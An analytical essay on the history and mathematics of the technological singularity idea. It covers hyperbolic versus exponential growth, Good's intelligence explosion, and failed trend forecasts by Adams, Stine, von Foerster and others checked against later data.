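# The idea of a technological singularity in the 1980s, and Vernor Vinge's 1993 account of superhuman intelligence

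## Why a graph of progress can look like a wall

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which change driven by technology makes existing models of the future useless. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which the usual rules stop holding. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used it in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. He gave the idea its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly afterwards. Other writers came to the idea of a similar break by plotting measures of technical progress against time and asking where the steepening lines led.

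Readers have often taken the two arguments for one. The graphs come first here, because their mathematics is short and settles a good deal.

Fast growth alone does not cause a break in progress. If computers double in power every two years for the next century, they will become extremely powerful, but anyone with a ruler and logarithmic paper can work out how powerful they will be in any given year. A break occurs only if something interrupts the growth, or if the growth is of a kind that cannot continue past a certain date.

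### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Let x be some measure of progress (computing power per dollar would do) and let t be time in years. Exponential growth obeys the equation

dx/dt = kx

which means that x grows by the same percentage every year. The solution is x = x0·exp(kt), where x0 is the starting level, and the doubling time is always 0.693/k. With k = 0.0693 a year, x doubles every ten years for ever. It becomes enormous and it is never infinite.

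Hyperbolic growth obeys

dx/dt = kx^(1+e)

where e is a positive number, a plain parameter here and not the 2.718 of natural logarithms. Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of kx^e, which rises as x rises. The more there is, the faster it multiplies. To find how long the climb takes, add up the time for each small step. A step of size dx takes dx/(kx^(1+e)) years, and the sum of all the steps from x0 to infinity comes to

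T = 1/(e k x0^e)

which is a finite number of years. At any earlier time the level is x = x0/(1 − t/T)^(1/e), and at t = T the formula requires a division by zero. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, study this law as a model of AI software that does the research that improves AI software; the formula that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted to world population in 1960 is an older member of the family.

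If k = 0.0693, x0 = 1 and e = 1, then T is 14.4 years. The first doubling takes 7.2 years, the second 3.6 and the third 1.8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total time approaches 14.4 years as the doublings continue, but never passes it. An exponential that starts at the same level and growth rate grows only about 2.7-fold in that time.

| Years elapsed | Years left before T | Hyperbolic growth | Exponential growth |
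|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 10.8 | 3.6 | 4 | 2.12 |
| 12.6 | 1.8 | 8 | 2.40 |
| 13.5 | 0.9 | 16 | 2.55 |
| 14.4 | about 5 days | 1,024 | 2.72 |

The tenth doubling ends about five days before T, and the twentieth about seven minutes before it. On a graph, the curve looks like a wall because it is almost vertical near T.

Such growth can look unremarkable at first. If e is 0.1 instead of 1, the first doubling takes 9.7 years, close to the exponential's ten, and each later doubling is only about 7 per cent shorter than the last. The curve still goes to infinity after 144 years, but someone with a few decades of noisy data would struggle to tell it from steady exponential growth. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an idealised observer would need to see to tell steady arrivals from accelerating ones. This observer sees every improvement arrive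 and knows the starting rate, which is much more than real observers know. With improvements of 10 per cent each and the value of e that they use for illustration (0.39), their formula shows that an observer who tolerates a 5 per cent chance of error has to watch about thirty improvements. By then, roughly two thirds of the expected time to the divergence has passed.

Growth can also outpace every exponential without becoming infinite at a finite date, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). If growth follows dx/dt = f(x), the time x takes to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(x) from x0 upwards. For f(x) = kx^(1+e), that integral is finite, so x reaches infinity at a finite date. For f(x) = x·log(x), the integral is infinite, and the solution is a double exponential, x0 raised to the power exp(t). It eventually passes any exponential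 but still has a finite value in every future year. Faster-than-exponential growth is therefore not enough to produce a wall, though people often write as if it were.

The S-curve starts like an exponential and then runs out of room. Its simplest version, the logistic equation, is

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K)

where K is a ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and nobody would notice it. Growth in absolute terms is fastest at half the ceiling and then fades. Start at 1 with the same k and a ceiling of 1,000. After 50 years the S-curve stands at 31 and the exponential at 32. After 100 years they stand at about 506 and 1,020, and after 150 years at 970 and nearly 33,000. Half a century of data, five full doublings, would contain almost no sign of the ceiling.

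Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. He treats the vertical asymptote as physicists treat singularities in their equations, as a sign of where the model must fail and something it leaves out must take over. On that reading, a hyperbola can describe growth well for a long time and still be wrong near the asymptote, and T is the latest date by which growth must stop following the curve.

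### The bend that moves

Most of the famous graphs of technical progress are exponentials, and an exponential has no special point. When a century of growth with a ten-year doubling time is plotted on ordinary graph paper, the last ten years fill the top half of the sheet and the ten before that fill another quarter, while the first fifty years occupy the bottom 3 per cent and look flat. Growth seems to turn a corner somewhere in the last two or three decades. Extending the graph by another century and shrinking it to fit the same sheet flattens the old corner and produces an identical one near the new right-hand edge.

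Because exp(k(t+s)) = exp(ks)·exp(kt), moving s years along the curve multiplies every height by the same constant. Each stretch of the curve is therefore a vertically scaled copy of any other stretch of equal length. Plotting the heights on a logarithmic scale removes the corner and leaves a straight line of slope k.

Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, built an objection on this in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay that he posted on his blog in 2006 and reposted twenty years later. If the singularity is the near-vertical part of an exponential on a linear chart, he argues, then it turns up at whatever date the chart happens to end. A chart-maker in 1800 would have found it in 1800. Kelly reproduces a set of drawings by Philip Winston that make the point by eye: a curve looks vertical at a date thirty years ahead, but extend it by ten years and that date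 lies on the gentle slope, with a new vertical part beyond it. The singularity is "always near" because it is a product of the framing. (Kelly says that an exponential comes out straight on a log-log graph. It does so when only the vertical axis is logarithmic.)

Kelly's objection is decisive against anyone who sees a wall in an exponential curve, but it does not apply to a true hyperbola. In the worked example, the date T is 14.4 years away however the graph is drawn, and on a logarithmic scale the line bends upward and still goes vertical at T. Kelly's argument therefore does not support his general claim that the mathematical singularity is an illusion.

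Kelly has a better case against one kind of chart, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in the history of life and technology. Its time axis shows years before the present on a logarithmic scale. Because such a scale has no zero, a straight line on the chart will always approach the present, whatever date the chart-maker treats as the present. He reports that the journalist Kevin Drum extended the line past the point where Kurzweil had stopped it, thirty years back, and that it reached the day on which Drum was writing.

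### Curves that flatten, and the reply

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist who did early work on digital currency, raises a different objection. He argues that every growth curve that looks exponential or steeper for a time eventually turns into something like an S-curve, because known physics limits how much information a given amount of matter can process. The amount of matter within reach can grow no faster than the cube of elapsed time, which any exponential eventually overtakes and a hyperbola overtakes sooner.

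This is hard to fault as a statement about the very long run, and it rules out infinite progress, but its practical effect depends on how high the ceiling is. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), accepts that there are physical limits but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near them. A hard ceiling a million times above the starting level would cut off the hyperbola of the worked example less than eight minutes before T, so progress would still look like a wall to people living through it.

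It is also hard to tell from the data where the ceiling is before growth reaches it. METR, an organisation that measures the length of task an AI model can complete half the time, in skilled-human working time, had described the trend in its figures as exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to those figures instead, with its midpoint on 6 June 2025, and concludes that a plateau might be close. An S-curve's midpoint is at half its ceiling, so this fit left room for only one more doubling after that date. Growth has since passed that ceiling. By November 2026 METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, was reporting a doubling time of about 3.6 months and task lengths of up to 27 hours, against about one hour in March 2025. The paper's more cautious remark, that data alone cannot exclude either shape, has held up better than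 its suggestion of a plateau, and it applies equally to people who are sure that growth is exponential.

The usual answer to the flattening objection is that a trend can consist of many S-curves. As vacuum tubes approached their limits, transistors replaced them, and integrated circuits followed. Progress in each technology flattened, but computers kept getting more powerful. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, described recent hardware progress as "lying atop the curves of individual technologies". If each technology's limit is ten times that of the one before, and a new one takes over every 33 years, overall performance doubles about every ten years for as long as new technologies keep arriving.

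The reply depends entirely on that last condition, and the only evidence it offers for it is the past. That evidence is biased, because people draw these chains in fields where successors appeared. They rarely draw one for the cruising speed of airliners, which has hardly changed since the 1960s. Vinge himself was wary of this inference. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, he told an audience of programmers that exponential growth can collapse, saturate or continue, and advised them not to accept "a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated".

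The second gap matters more for the idea of a break. Even an endless supply of successors, arriving at equal intervals, yields only exponential growth, which has no wall. A wall requires the intervals between new technologies to shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite. A graph can show intervals shrinking this way, but it gives no reason to expect them to.

### Good's intelligence explosion

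I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave a reason. Turing had come close to it in 1951, when he said he expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). In an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good foresaw an "explosion" once people had a machine good enough to design a better one. The widely quoted version is a single paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long paper about neural networks, memory and meaning.

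Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He infers that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

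The step where the machine is a better designer than its makers is close to true by definition. The doubtful parts of the argument come before and after that step.

One question is whether anybody can build the first machine. Good gave little support for thinking so. B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that building a machine merely as clever as a person would be a waste of effort, because people already have a cheaper way of producing human brains. Good answered that if such a machine were possible, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no calculation. He concluded that someone would more likely than not build one within the twentieth century, which nobody did. Kelly doubts this step more generally, arguing that a chimpanzee is much cleverer than an ant but still cannot make a mind cleverer than its own, and that people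 might be in the same position. That was a reasonable doubt in 2006, but AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure for August 2026 of 3.1 working days of agent runtime for every human working day, but note that such a figure measures activity and doesn't estimate how fast the feedback runs.

The other doubtful part is the word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvements may stop or add up to little. Chalmers states the reasoning as an induction in which a first machine more intelligent than any human makes a significantly more intelligent second one, the second makes a third, and so on until the sequence reaches superintelligence. The induction depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent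 systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the forty-ninth is over a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, even an infinite sequence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Both sequences satisfy Good's premises, since each machine designs a better one.

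The dispute over Good's argument is mostly about which of these sequences is nearer the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who defends the explosive case, lays out the range in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). At the pessimistic end, most interesting problems demand exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so a machine that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. In the middle, returns are about what the human economy has had for decades, and growth stays roughly exponential, perhaps at a faster rate. Yudkowsky supports the explosive end by pointing to human evolution, which did not take exponentially longer for each substantial gain in thinking power. He adds that people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, whereas an AI could. These are reasons to take the possibility seriously, but they fall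 well short of justifying Good's "unquestionably", and Yudkowsky presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

Even if the proportionality thesis holds, the argument so far doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each generation is better than the last by the same percentage and takes a year to build, the result is ordinary exponential growth, with no wall. Yudkowsky's own illustration, the first nuclear reactor, shows how much the timing matters. In Chicago in December 1942, each neutron in Enrico Fermi's pile produced on average 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late. If every neutron had emerged immediately, the same multiplication would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second.

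A finite date also requires the time per generation to shrink. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically separate from the intelligence explosion. If computers double in speed every two years of their designers' working time, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the whole series takes four years. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had put a version of this into equations in 1985.

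Ord's main result is that a fixed minimum time for one trip round the loop prevents the curve from ever going vertical in any such scheme, however fast the improvements grow. Li and colleagues prove the same for their model with a fixed delay, in which growth is double exponential instead. In real research, factories take years to build, experiments take time to run, and training a model takes weeks or months. If any of these delays has a minimum length, so does each trip round the loop. Growth could still be far beyond anything in history, but its graph would have no vertical asymptote.

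Good's mechanism does, however, give a meaning to the exponent e, which can otherwise only be fitted to data. In the model that Li and colleagues start from, e is a measure of how strongly research output responds to more research labour, minus a measure of how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The central estimates that they borrow are 1.40 and 1.01, which makes e equal to 0.39. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the divergence comes in 16.65 months if that figure describes the initial growth rate and in 19 months if it describes the first actual doubling. Li and colleagues offer these dates only as illustrations, and the dates depend heavily on the labour figure. In the growth theory that Ord describes, that figure cannot exceed 1, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work and produce less than twice the progress. With 1 in place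 of 1.40, e becomes slightly negative and the model no longer produces a divergence at any date.

### Two meanings of "the wall"

"The wall" can mean the near-vertical part of a plotted curve or the limit past which nobody can foresee events. The phrase seems to have entered this subject through Vinge, who used it in the second sense. Looking back in 1993 over the previous three decades, he wrote that science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". However carefully they extrapolated, they arrived at things they could not know. Nothing suggests that the 1980s had a standard term or a school of that name. In his fiction of those years, as quoted by the Long Now Foundation, Vinge wrote of "a place where extrapolation breaks down", which also refers to foresight rather than a curve.

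Either kind of wall can occur without the other. A hyperbola goes vertical at T, yet its formula gives the exact level of x at every moment before T. A modest, smooth rise in machine intelligence could end all useful forecasting once machines begin to make decisions that people cannot follow, even if no plotted quantity did anything unusual at that point. Vinge made this distinction explicit in his September 2005 talk, describing a singularity as "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite".

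Good's paper already contains this second wall, though he did not dwell on it. He had firm views about how people would build the first ultraintelligent machine, down to the tiny radio transmitters that might connect its artificial neurons. But he declined to predict how the machines that followed, all designed by other machines, would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

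## Forecasts from trend curves before 1980

Good argued from a mechanism, not a trend curve. Other writers, one of them half a century earlier, predicted dates from where their curves ended and said much less about what would cause the event. Nearly all of those dates have passed, so anyone can check the predictions.

### Henry Adams and the square-root rule

In 1904, as Allen recounts in *Faster, Faster* (1952), the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "law of acceleration", noting that world coal output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams tried to derive a timetable from this acceleration.

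He took the word "phase" from physical chemistry, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance, which changes suddenly from one to another at a critical point. He proposed that human thought changes phase in the same way. A Religious Phase had lasted from the beginnings of thought until about 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes opened a Mechanical Phase. The dynamo had since turned society towards an Electric Phase. An Ethereal Phase would follow, in which people would think in pure mathematics and metaphysics.

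Adams needed a law to date the later phases. He first tried using the acceleration of the comet of 1843 as it fell towards the sun as a model, but dropped it because society had sped up far more. By any measure he could think of (horsepower, calories, volts), society's movement had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900. He then borrowed what he called the electric "law of squares". Under this law, the speed of thought in each phase would be the square of its speed in the previous phase, and each phase would last the square root of the previous phase's length.

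If the Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the Religious Phase before it must have lasted 300 × 300 = 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last √300, or about 17 years, and end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last the square root of that, about four years, and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities" in 1921.

Later writers often credit Adams with the date 2025 instead. Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, gives it as Adams's prediction without qualification. Adams reached "about 2025" by allowing that a physicist might want to extend the Mechanical Phase by another hundred years, which he said would hardly change the last term of the series. He also thought that the phase might have already ended, around 1870, but he did not work out that case.

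| Mechanical Phase ends | Its length | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Thought reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870 | 270 years | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1900 | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 2000 | 400 years | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 or 2025 |

Adams wrote 19 years after the first of these dates. His two final phases together never last more than about 25 years, so his forecast is little more than the date he chose for the end of the Mechanical Phase, plus a couple of decades.

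A worse fault of the rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, which gives a next phase of 60 months, or five years. Counting in months, Adams would have put the limit of thought in 1905, and counting in decades, in 1978. Even in years, the rule sets no end date, and the series stops in 1921 only because Adams listed no more phases. Repeated square roots shrink towards 1, not zero (300, 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2), so every further phase would last at least a year and the series would go on for ever.

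His measurements don't require such a rule either. A thousandfold rise in a century is ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling every ten years, the same pace as the coal. He took the squares from the analogy with electricity. The only result he could compare with outside knowledge was the 90,000 years, which was close to the 100,000 years he thought most anthropologists would accept as the minimum age of human thought.

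Adams was less committed to the date than his later reputation suggests. He allowed that thought might settle into a long stationary period after 1921, or that people might gain control of "cosmic forces on a cosmic scale". He left it to physicists to replace his numbers with better ones, and they soon abandoned the concept of the ether.

### Ulam's report of a conversation with von Neumann

The word "singularity" entered the subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on quantum theory, game theory and the design of early computers. He died in February 1957, and his friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958) for the American Mathematical Society. On its fifth page, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in how people live, which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity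 in the history of the race", past which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

Ulam reports nothing more of the conversation. He does not date it, put the remark in quotation marks or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". Stephens dates von Neumann's use of it to 1958, but that is the year of Ulam's article. The remark includes no graph, predicted date or mention of intelligent machines, although von Neumann was working on a theory of automata at the end of his life. In a December 1957 letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam said he had written his first draft in haste to meet a deadline and had not yet corrected it.

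The paragraph containing the remark about a singularity is mainly about von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. Ulam quotes him as saying that "the present curiosities in science may cease" and that people's minds may turn to entirely different things. The singularity remark follows as a second example of von Neumann's thoughts on where humanity was going. In context, it is closer to a worry about what people will care about than to a forecast of unlimited progress.

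The word "essential" may matter, because complex analysis distinguishes an essential singularity from a pole. At a pole, a function goes to infinity in an orderly way, as 1/z does at z = 0 and a hyperbola does at its date T. At an essential singularity, a function has no limit, finite or infinite. The function exp(1/z), for example, takes every value except zero arbitrarily close to z = 0. If Ulam meant the term technically, it fits an unforeseeable future much better than it fits a quantity that becomes infinite. But he may have used "essential" only in its ordinary sense of "fundamental".

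Ulam wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading up to the Second World War, and about its military course, were "amazingly correct". He also wrote that after the war von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not happen.

### Friday, 13 November 2026

Von Foerster and two colleagues in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois supplied what Adams and Ulam lacked, an explicit equation fitted to data. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, start from the usual assumption that crowding slows the growth of a population, which leads to an S-curve. They accept it for fruit flies in milk bottles. People, however, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at feeding and protecting itself. They therefore let growth per head rise with numbers:

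dN/dt = a·N^(1+1/k)

where N is world population and a and k are constants to be found from the data. This is the hyperbolic equation, with 1/k in the place of the exponent e. The solution is N = K/τ^k, where τ is the number of years left before the divergence and K is a further constant.

They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted all the constants by least squares. The result was

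N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with a typical error of about 7 per cent over two thousand years. Because k is so close to 1, each doubling takes half of the time that remains. The uncertainty on the date was five and a half years either way, so naming a day was a joke. The decimal .87 points to the middle of November, the 13th was a Friday, and it was also von Foerster's birthday, as UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from his university's alumni association, notes.

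Pessimists of the time expected population to outgrow the food supply. Von Foerster and colleagues replied that technology had kept up with population growth for a hundred generations and would probably do so for three more, so people would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They proposed reducing the average family to just over two children.

They also checked how early the date could have been found. They say Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years using the population figures available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. When run backwards, the formula wrongly puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed, because it assumes communication even when there were too few people to communicate.

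The date passed three weeks ago, with about 8.3 billion people alive. Putting mid-year dates into the formula shows how the prediction went wrong.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

For thirty years the world had more people than this supposedly absurd formula predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, observes that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the date. But the growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year, when the formula required only 1.7. By 2020 it had fallen to about 1 per cent, when the formula required more than 15. Growth therefore stopped following the formula in the late 1960s, but the total took another quarter of a century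 to drop below the curve, so the formula would have seemed to be doing well until the early 1990s to someone who watched only the total.

The food supply grew much as von Foerster and colleagues had predicted, but they wrongly assumed that a more capable society would turn its gains into more children. As people became richer and fewer of their children died, they chose smaller families, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. Average family size worldwide is now a little over two children, which is what von Foerster and colleagues had called for. From May 2025, their formula also had the population doubling in less time than a pregnancy takes, a biological limit that actual growth never came near.

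Researchers have re-examined the hyperbolic population curve as its predicted date approached. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) plots one divided by the population against time. This is a good test because a simple hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches zero on the date of the divergence. The paper finds that the data from 1700 to 2000 follow such a line, which would reach zero in 2030. More recent points depart from the line, and the paper fits them with another curve that has a population peak instead of a singularity. It overstates the fit up to 2000, since a hyperbola that diverges in 2030 requires growth of more than 3 per cent a year in 2000, and the actual rate was about 1.3 per cent.

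*Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s and describes the past six decades as a reversal of the earlier pattern. It also reports that later fits gave exponents ranging from 0.7 to 1. Von Foerster and colleagues had given an exponent of 0.990 ± 0.009, which now looks far too precise.

A more theoretical treatment, *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), derives the hyperbola as an approximation. In its model, growth per head rises exponentially with population, and a straight line approximates the exponential while the effect is small. The approximation breaks down close to the date when the hyperbola becomes infinite, but the full equation diverges even sooner because an exponential rises faster than the line that replaced it. Population could stay finite only if the feedback between population size and growth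 weakened or reversed, which it did.

### Stine's curves

G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science fiction writer, applied the same kind of extrapolation to almost everything. His essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" appeared in May 1961, and *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* is a long excerpt from it. Stine criticized his fellow writers for using ordinary exponential curves when the real ones were steeper.

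Stine's main example was speed. He started with a man running at about 10 miles an hour in 30,000 BC, then a horse at 30, ships at up to 40 by 1800, a train at 128 in 1905, and aircraft at 200 in the 1920s and at twice the speed of sound in 1952. Each kind of vehicle levelled off and a faster kind replaced it, so the combined curve kept getting steeper. Later writers used the same chain of S-curves for computers. The curve still bent upwards when he plotted speed on a logarithmic scale, even when he also compressed the time scale. Stine concluded that "manned vehicles will be able to achieve near-infinite speeds by 1982", and suspected that he was being cautious.

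Stine had some reason for confidence. The US Air Force's research office had drawn the speed curve in 1953, and according to Stine its officers used the curve to predict that something would reach orbital velocity late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. But Stine told this story after the event, and the curve could not have been much of a guide to a launch date that depended on two governments' budgets.

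The other curves went the same way, all of them turning vertical before 2000:

- By 1981 one person would control as much energy as the sun generates. That is roughly twenty trillion times what all of humanity uses today.
- Anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. For that, life expectancy has to rise by at least a year every year, and even in the longest-lived countries it has typically risen by about three months.
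- Early in the twenty-first century the Earth would run out of room for its people. This was von Foerster's curve again, and it broke for the same reason.
- By 1970 a computer might have as many circuits as the brain, which Stine put at four billion. Single processors did not hold that many transistors until the early 2010s, and current estimates of the brain's neurons are about twenty times higher.

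Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach near-infinite speed. He wrote that a trend curve may tell you what to expect but "it doesn't tell you how it is going to happen". He still took the steepness of the curve as evidence that a great breakthrough in propulsion must be close, but a steeper curve does not make the next invention more likely. The Apollo astronauts reached about 25,000 miles an hour by the end of the 1960s, and nobody has gone much faster since. Hal Finney, a programmer, wrote in a mailing-list post (1997) that the rate of progress had levelled off.

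In *STINE*, a passage from his book on the singularity, Broderick (1997) calls the curves bogus because each one joined four or five quite different histories. Running, riding and rocketry have little in common beyond a unit of measurement. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the computing curve, which kept rising for decades. Computing kept improving because smaller transistors were both cheaper and faster, and the industry paid for each generation by selling the one before. Faster passenger vehicles, however, needed far more energy, and few people would pay for more speed once they could cross an ocean in a few hours.

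Stine's treatment of computers is the most revealing part of his essay for the later history of the idea. He asked whether such machines would think and repair themselves, and whether they might solve problems with too many variables for people. But computers were fifth on his list of six items, next to longer schooling, and he told writers to assume that mankind would not let its machines replace it. He did not consider that a thinking machine might drive the other curves, and Good's idea that machines might do the inventing is missing from the essay. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, found many of the key ideas of the singularity in the essay, along with a lesson in how badly simple extrapolation can fail.

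Stine returned to the subject in *Analog* in January 1985, after the 1982 deadline had passed, in an essay titled "State of the Art: Science Fiction is Still Too Conservative!" According to Broderick, who quotes from the essay and dates it to 1986, Stine left out his most extravagant trends. His forecast no longer had an asymptote. He now expected that in a hundred years people would be "many, rich, and largely in control of the forces of nature", barring bad luck and poor management.

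### Stent and the end of progress

Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, also believed that progress had been accelerating for thousands of years, and in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) he concluded that it was about to stop. The chemist Richard Dickerson and the biologist Max Delbrück, both at Caltech, reviewed the book side by side in 1970. Stent had once worked in Delbrück's research group.

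Stent argued that people strive to control the world around them because they grow up insecure. In his account, progress makes life more secure, and parents who live in security raise children with less of that drive. The faster progress goes, the sooner it erodes the ambition it depends on. Stent thought this drive had begun to decline in the nineteenth century, and he saw the next stage of the decline among the hippies outside his laboratory. He expected progress to reach its upper limit within a few decades at most, followed by a comfortable, idle society that he compared to Polynesia.

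He argued separately that chemistry and biology had a finite subject matter and would soon have no deep problems left. Physics had no such limit, in his view, but its experiments were becoming too expensive and its questions too obscure. He considered mathematics endless too, though perhaps beyond the abilities the human brain had evolved.

Delbrück found the case for a limit persuasive, but noted that Stent treated Berkeley as typical of the world and assumed that affluence would spread across the globe rather quickly. Dickerson was much less convinced. He complained that Stent was inconsistent in calling chemistry a dead end because it was finite and physics a dead end because it was infinite. His better objection is that farming, which began around 9000 BC, also freed people from a daily struggle for food, so by Stent's reasoning it should have produced idleness. Instead the surplus supported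 full-time craftsmen and eventually led to cities and writing, which a scholar of hunting who mourned the loss of the hunter's virtues would not have foreseen.

Dickerson has mostly turned out to be right. Within four years of the book, biologists were cutting and splicing genes, which made Stent's own field one of the busiest in science. But Stent had a point about the aggregate figures. American productivity growth has been slower since about 1970 than in the decades before, so a forecast of slowing progress came closer than a forecast of infinite speed, although hippies had little to do with the slowdown. Stent and Stine drew opposite conclusions from much the same acceleration in the same decade. Stent believed that success weakens its own cause, while Stine believed that it would keep strengthening it, and they could not have settled the disagreement from the curve up to the 1960s.

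### Testing the long curve

The blogger Scott Alexander discusses von Foerster's formula in *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), an essay he labels very speculative and credits largely to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Alexander plots the doubling time of world economic output, rather than population, against the number of years before 2020, using logarithmic scales. Until around 1960, the points follow a line on which the doubling time would reach zero in the early twenty-first century, as expected under hyperbolic growth. After that, doubling times stop getting shorter.

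A chart whose axis counts back from the present is open to the same objection Kelly made to Kurzweil's chart. Alexander concedes that 2020 is arbitrary, but says that plotting doubling time against the size of the economy gives a similar pattern. That plot doesn't depend on a chosen date, so the choice of axis alone doesn't explain the acceleration.

He argues that people were both the product of growth and its cause. More food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and better ideas meant more food. Industrial economies put their gains into machines and higher incomes instead of larger families, and "tractors can't invent things", so the feedback loop broke and growth steadied. He adds that AI could restore the loop, since money could buy more artificial researchers directly.

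The account is plausible, though Alexander is careless with some details. He says population left von Foerster's curve in 1961, but it was ahead of the curve then and stayed ahead for another three decades. He also describes growth since then as a constant 2 per cent, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of about 3.7 per cent a year.

That last figure comes from *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a careful statistical study of the long curve. David Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimated gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 dollars, it rose from $1.6 billion to $73.6 trillion. A hyperbola fits this history very well, but an exponential fits it badly.

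Roodman improved on von Foerster's equation by adding chance. Plagues, wars and lucky inventions push his simulated economies off course, and each push affects everything that follows. He fitted this model to the data and ran it forward 10,000 times from 2019. In half of the runs, output reached infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output merely possible, but in the model the probability that output would never reach infinity was one in 10^69.

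A probability like one in 10^69 assumes that the model is right. Roodman tested that assumption separately. For a series of dates, he fitted the model only to earlier data and checked where the next observation fell among its predictions. If the model were sound, the observations would be spread evenly across the predicted percentiles. Instead, three consecutive observations of output, for 1820, 1870 and 1913, were above the 90th percentile, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break than the model allows. (Alexander suggests that it was not a break.) All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions.

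The recent shortfall has grown since Roodman wrote. His fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Those two figures imply growth of nearly 7 per cent in 2020 and more than 8 per cent in 2026. The world economy has lately been growing at about 3 per cent a year.

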